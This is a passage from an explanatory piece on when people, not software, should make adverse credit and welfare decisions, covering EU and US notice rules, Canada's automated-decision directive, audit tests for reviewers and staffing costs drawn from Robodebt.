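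For the car-loan applicant, such an explanation might read: "We counted two missed payments. With one, we would have approved you." She could then check whether she had really missed both. This kind of explanation also gives a reviewer something specific to investigate, unlike a general complaint that the score seems unfair.

Companies can still claim trade secrecy, but they can't use it to refuse all explanation. They must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This protects applicants in principle, but it can be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed the customer more information, over five years before the CJEU explained what that required.

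### The American approach: reasons without a reviewer

In American federal law, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons for a refusal but do not require a person to make or review it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify a consumer of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough.

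The reasons a lender gives must match the factors it actually used. If an underwriter refuses an application from the gray band, the reasons must cover both the score and the underwriter's assessment. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that two years would have been enough. The applicant learns which fact to check but not how much it mattered, which is less than the CJEU's ruling would give her.

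Complex models make even this duty harder to meet, because a score can depend on how thousands of details combine. In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) addressed lenders that use AI and choose reasons from the agency's sample checklist, which may not include the real reason.

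The CFPB withdrew both pieces of guidance on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records, so lenders no longer have the regulator's explicit warning against excusing a vague notice by pointing to a complicated model. They still can't use that excuse, because the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B.

In 2026 the agency made a larger change to the rules on discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that a rule in effect since 21 July removed the "effects test" from the regulation. Under that test, a neutral policy that put one group at an unjustified disadvantage could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The two-year residence rule in the earlier example is the kind of policy the test could prohibit. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act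 Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the new rule severely weakens the agency's enforcement of fair lending.

The CFPB says in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that its amendments clarify what the Act requires. They do not concern notices of refusal, so an American applicant still learns why a lender refused her. But her notice cannot show that the same reason excludes far more people from one group than another. The amendments also remove the effects test from Regulation B, which gives lenders less reason to look for such patterns themselves.

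### Which applications should a person see?

A review changes the outcome only if the reviewer learns enough to move the applicant across the cut-off. Here are three invented applicants to the lender that refuses anyone with a 20% or greater chance of defaulting.

| Software's estimate of default | What the underwriter discovers | New estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | The applicant has just got a permanent job | 15% | Approve |
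| 45% | The applicant has just got a permanent job | 35% | Refuse |
| 45% | The unpaid debt in the file belongs to someone else with the same name | 8% | Approve |

The first two applicants have the same good news, but it helps only the one near the cut-off, which is the argument for sending borderline applications to a person. At a 15% chance of default, the lender expects to earn A$250 on the loan. If half an hour of an underwriter's time costs A$37.50 and one borderline refusal in five turns out to be a loan like this, each review brings in A$50 on average, more than it costs.

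That calculation depends on the underwriter obtaining new evidence and judging it well. Lenders should therefore give underwriters time to contact applicants, and assess the underwriters partly on how their loans turn out.

A rule that covers only borderline cases would miss the third applicant. The software put her far above the cut-off because her file contained someone else's debt. Errors like this can produce any score, so a person should investigate disputed data whatever the software's estimate. Unlike a prediction, the ownership of a debt is a fact that a reviewer can check. Correcting the credit bureau's record would also help her with other lenders.

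Reviewing only disputed data misses errors that people don't know are in their file. An applicant may not realise that a debt isn't hers if the notice lists only "unpaid debt" without naming the creditor. Some people will also give up after a refusal or borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Lenders could help some of these people by automatically checking identity when a serious debt does not fit the rest of the file, such as one from a city where the applicant has never lived.

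The case for having a person review every refusal is weaker. The second applicant would probably get the same answer, and the lender would pass on the cost of the review to its borrowers. Review makes more sense for an applicant with very little credit history, even if her score is far from the cut-off, because that score may be little more than a guess. The experiment with suppliers suggests that human knowledge is most useful for borrowers like her, provided that somebody has it or can get it from her landlord or employer.

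## Where human review should be mandatory

A lender can let software refuse most applicants if a person investigates when someone disputes the data. A welfare agency would repeat Robodebt if it let software raise debts from averaged annual income and had a person investigate only after a dispute. A workable rule for mandatory review has to be based on the reason these cases differ, and an agency has to be able to apply it before launching a system.

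### Six tests

A person should make an adverse decision, before it takes effect, if at least one of these is true:

- the law calls for judgement;
- a decisive fact could be missing from the data;
- the harm would arrive before a review could undo it;
- the affected person would have to disprove the system's claim.

If none of these conditions is true, software can decide, and a person can review the decision on request. The more people a single fault could affect, the more thoroughly the agency must test the system, whether a person or software makes the decisions.

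The rule covers only adverse decisions because reviewing approvals too would leave too little time for reviewing refusals. Oriol Mir, a legal scholar, also distinguishes favourable from unfavourable automated decisions, and discretionary from non-discretionary ones, in a book edited by Hofmann and Pflücke (2024). An agency should apply the test to each result rather than to the system as a whole, so that the same program can approve one claim and pass the next to a caseworker.

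Software can establish that a man missed an appointment, but a person has to judge whether his excuse was reasonable. Many decisions involve both fact and judgement, so agencies should go through the legislation to identify which questions need a person, and do so again whenever it changes. In the law on Australia's unemployment payments, changing "must" to "may" was enough to make cancellation require an official's judgement.

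Every file leaves something out, so the test for missing facts needs a numerical threshold. Suppose an agency calls 300 people whose claims its software is about to refuse, and changes six of the decisions based on what they say. If each call and its follow-up checks cost A$37.50, the agency spends A$1,875 for each mistake it corrects. That is reasonable when the correction restores someone's only income, but too much when it approves a A$300 loan.

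A review can undo the harm of a wrong decision only if it is quick enough. Even the Australian welfare agency's 49-day target is too long for someone who pays rent from a fortnightly benefit, unless the agency keeps paying the benefit during the review. An urgent new application needs either a person to decide it from the start or an interim payment.

If an agency claims, as in Robodebt, that someone earned money in particular fortnights but has no direct evidence, an official should have to find that evidence before the agency demands payment. This requirement may not be needed if the agency already holds pay records for those fortnights, because the person then only has to point out a specific mistake in them.

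A fault that affects one case in 200 harms five people in a scheme of 1,000 cases, and 5,000 people in a scheme of a million. Human review of each case does little to prevent this harm if officials follow the same faulty rule, as Michigan's investigators did when they averaged people's wages. The agency should also recheck a random sample of finished cases against the law and the original evidence. A sample of about 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one case with this fault, however large the scheme is. Those checks would take 300 hours at half an hour each.

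### Canada's directive

Canada already links human involvement to the seriousness of a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels.

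The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software or a person |
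| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software or a person |
| III | 51% to 75% | High, ongoing and difficult to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high and irreversible | A person |

At Levels III and IV, people must also take part at specific points before the final decision. A Level III system needs approval from the head of the department, and a Level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

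Another 41 questions cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for these, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. For example, a system that scores 95 points for risk, or 56% of the maximum, is at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48%, which puts it at Level II, where software may make the final decision. The department gets this exemption for its answers to a questionnaire, before the system has dealt with any real clients.

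Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025 to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026). The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV. They also required departments to record complaints and human overrides, and to use them to find and correct faults. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) still described the human-decision rule as mandatory, although it cited the 2023 text.

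One weakness of the tool is that it adds different kinds of risk into a single score. Questions about impact account for 52 of the 169 points, and the type of decision accounts for another eight. A system with the highest possible score on both, and none elsewhere, would get 36% and land at Level II. Real systems would score some points in the other areas, but even the gravest harm does not by itself guarantee a human decision. The six tests would require human review if a system had even one serious problem.

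The tool's instructions also direct departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know which answer is correct. A department that has not studied how a benefit cut affects disabled people may therefore get a lower score than one that has studied it and found harm. It would be safer to give unknown answers the highest score until the department finds out. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reports a related criticism from the researcher Fenwick McKelvey, who said soon after the tool appeared that the score leaves room for interpretation. The department that wants the system also completes the assessment.

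The directive might not have covered Robodebt. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes systems that automate calculations or apply clear legal rules without replacing judgement. Officials could have described averaging as a calculation, although the better reading is that it replaced an officer's judgement about evidence, so the directive would have applied. The guide also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency (the country's tax authority) and systems that predate April 2020, unless a department has significantly modified those systems.

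Reevely (2021) reported in *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'* that government reviewers had warned in an unpublished 2021 draft that the rules were too narrow. Amendments in 2023 extended the rules to the government's internal services.

Outsiders have had trouble checking whether departments comply. Five years after the directive took effect, departments had published only 18 impact assessments, according to *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* in The Conversation. In November 2025 the government released a register of 409 AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that its entries rarely explained how departments trained staff to interpret a system's results or recognise its failures. Departments may train staff well without describing it in the register, but the public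 cannot tell whether they do.

### What makes a review meaningful

Requiring a person to make the final decision achieves little if that person cannot find or correct a mistake. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists practical controls for this problem in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist is voluntary, but an auditor could build tests from it.

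| Condition | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Find cases where the reviewer disagreed with the software, and check whether the payment or debt changed |
| Access to the underlying evidence | Give another official only what the reviewer saw, and ask whether it is enough to decide the case |
| Enough time | Have experienced staff review some files without a quota, and compare their times with the agency's normal times |
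| Recorded reasons | Shuffle the written reasons for 20 cases, and see whether another official can match them to the files |
| No penalty for disagreement | Compare the work needed to agree and to disagree, and the performance ratings of equally accurate staff who do each more often |
| A route for reporting repeated faults | Plant the same fault in several reviewers' files, and time how long the warning takes to reach someone who can pause the system |

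Several of these tests need good records. *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends logging what reviewers decide and what they considered, including when they override the system. The log should also show how long each file was open and which documents the reviewer read. These figures can mislead because a reviewer may leave a file open over lunch, so the auditor should also watch some reviews.

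The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and wants reviewers to be able to pause the whole system, without risking reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault. This power would have helped Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned her superiors about Robodebt but could not stop it. To limit the risk that one mistaken employee halts thousands of payments, an agency can restrict the pause to adverse decisions and have a senior official examine the problem within a day.

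An auditor can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by mixing invented files into their normal work, for example 100 with a wrong result and 100 with a right one. Reviewers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are invented. The auditor must also make sure that no test decision goes out to a real person.

The planted mistakes should include some that a reviewer can find only by investigating. For example, the screen may show a duplicated employer but not the dates when a student worked. The auditor therefore needs people to answer the phone as the student and the employer. A reviewer who never rings them will miss the error, as in a real case.

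If reviewers catch 80 of the 100 planted errors, their true hit rate for errors like these is probably between 71% and 87%. The correct files show how often they wrongly reverse correct decisions. The agency should set the pass mark before the test and base it on how often the software is wrong. As the earlier hit-rate example showed, reviewers who improve the results of a poor system can worsen those of a more accurate one.

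When reviewers fail, the agency should check their workload and the evidence available to them before blaming them. If they still fail with a manageable workload and enough evidence, the agency cannot count their review as protection. The EDPS says that a system should not go into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. This still allows software that prepares a case for an official to judge, because the official is then doing work the law requires rather than correcting faulty output.

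### Applying the tests to five decisions

The table assumes that the debt comes from annual income records and that the loans are ordinary consumer loans.

| | Granting a benefit | Cancelling a benefit | Raising a debt from matched data | Approving a loan | Refusing a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it adverse?** | No, if the person gets the full amount | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| **Does the law call for judgement?** | Sometimes | Often, such as about excuses | Yes, about the evidence | Rarely | Rarely |
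| **Could a decisive fact be missing?** | Sometimes | Often | Often | Sometimes | Mainly if the credit file is thin or wrong |
| **Is the harm fast or hard to reverse?** | Usually not | Yes | Yes, once collection begins | It can be, if the borrower cannot repay | Sometimes |
| **Must the person disprove a claim?** | No | Often | Yes | No | Only if the file is wrong |
| **How many could one fault reach?** | Every claimant | Every recipient | Everyone in the matched records | Every borrower | Every applicant |
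| **What should the rule require?** | Software may decide, with random checks | A person decides first | A person investigates first | Software may decide, with tests of affordability | Software may decide most cases, with review on request |

Supporters of all three views could accept automatic approval of a straightforward benefit claim, or of a loan if the lender tests whether its borrowers can afford the repayments. A partial award counts as an adverse decision, however, so the agency must apply the other tests to it.

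The case for a human decision is strongest when an agency cancels a benefit, because somebody has to judge whether the person had a reasonable excuse. A supporter of review on request might suggest that the agency keep paying until any dispute ends, which would address the speed of the harm without removing the need for that judgment. People who prefer testing would ask for proof that officials judge this well. If tests showed that they did not, the agency should improve their working conditions or simplify the law, because the software has no authority to exercise this discretion.

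Some cancellations need no judgement. If a payment ends by law on a child's 18th birthday, and the agency has verified the date of birth, software can stop it after giving notice. A caseworker could add little, though people who want a human to make every adverse decision would disagree.

Views differ more sharply on debts for which the agency has pay records for each fortnight. Supporters of review on request would let software calculate the debt, show the person the records and pause collection if they object. That is reasonable where the law leaves no discretion, random checks rarely find a missing fact, and the agency knows the person received the notice. If the person never replies and the agency cannot confirm delivery, a caseworker should examine the debt before anyone collects it.

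People disagree most about whether a person must review loan refusals. Those who think dignity requires a human decision would have an underwriter review every refusal. Supporters of review on request would have underwriters review only the refusals that applicants contest, while those who trust testing would compare refusals and repayments across groups. The experiments on lending support the last two approaches for ordinary applications, but a person should still review the application before the lender decides if the credit file contains very little or seems to include someone else's debt.

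### What the staff would cost

At its launch, Robodebt's online system sent 20,000 letters a week. If an official had spent 30 minutes reviewing each one, the work would have taken 10,000 hours a week, which is about 267 full-time staff at 37.5 hours each. The number of staff needed depends heavily on what the official does in each review.

| Time for each letter | Hours a week | Full-time staff |
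|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, to glance at the screen | 667 | 18 |
| 30 minutes, to read the file and ring the person | 10,000 | 267 |
| 3 hours, to obtain and check employer records | 60,000 | 1,600 |

These figures leave out holidays, sick leave and training. If those take up a fifth of paid time, the 267 becomes about 333. The EDPS also suggests that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects. That would double the number, so it makes more sense for cases where the first official is unsure or the harm would be severe.

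At A$75 an hour, the half-hour reviews would cost about A$39 million a year, or A$37.50 a letter. A three-hour investigation would cost about a tenth of the average Robodebt debt, so the investigations would pay for themselves if slightly more than one letter in ten led the agency to recover a real debt of that size. An agency that expects to lose money on them is in effect predicting that it will recover nothing from about nine in ten of its letters once somebody checks them.

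Skipping the investigation also moves some of the work to the public. If each of the 20,000 people spends five hours looking for payslips and arguing with the agency, together they spend 100,000 hours a week. The agency would need 60,000 hours to investigate every case for three hours. If the agency budgets only for its own staff, the worse method will look cheaper.

Agencies that still have too few staff should make fewer adverse decisions rather than shorten reviews until reviewers are only signing off. With 267 staff and three hours per case, an agency could investigate about 3,333 possible debts a week. It could start with the cases that have the largest discrepancies and the best evidence, and write off debts that would cost more to prove than they would recover.

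As a result, some people would keep money they were not entitled to. The agency could reduce that loss by collecting better records, so that fewer cases need a full investigation, or by asking the government to pay for more staff. If there are too few reviewers to check a cancellation, payments should continue until someone can review the case. If the government finds that too expensive, it can ask Parliament to replace the judgement with a clear rule, and Parliament can then debate who would lose money under it.

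If human review is mandatory only for cases with disputed data or very thin credit files, its cost is less likely to make lenders stop offering small loans. At A$37.50 per review, reviewing 5% of 100,000 refusals would cost A$187,500, while reviewing all of them would cost A$3.75 million.
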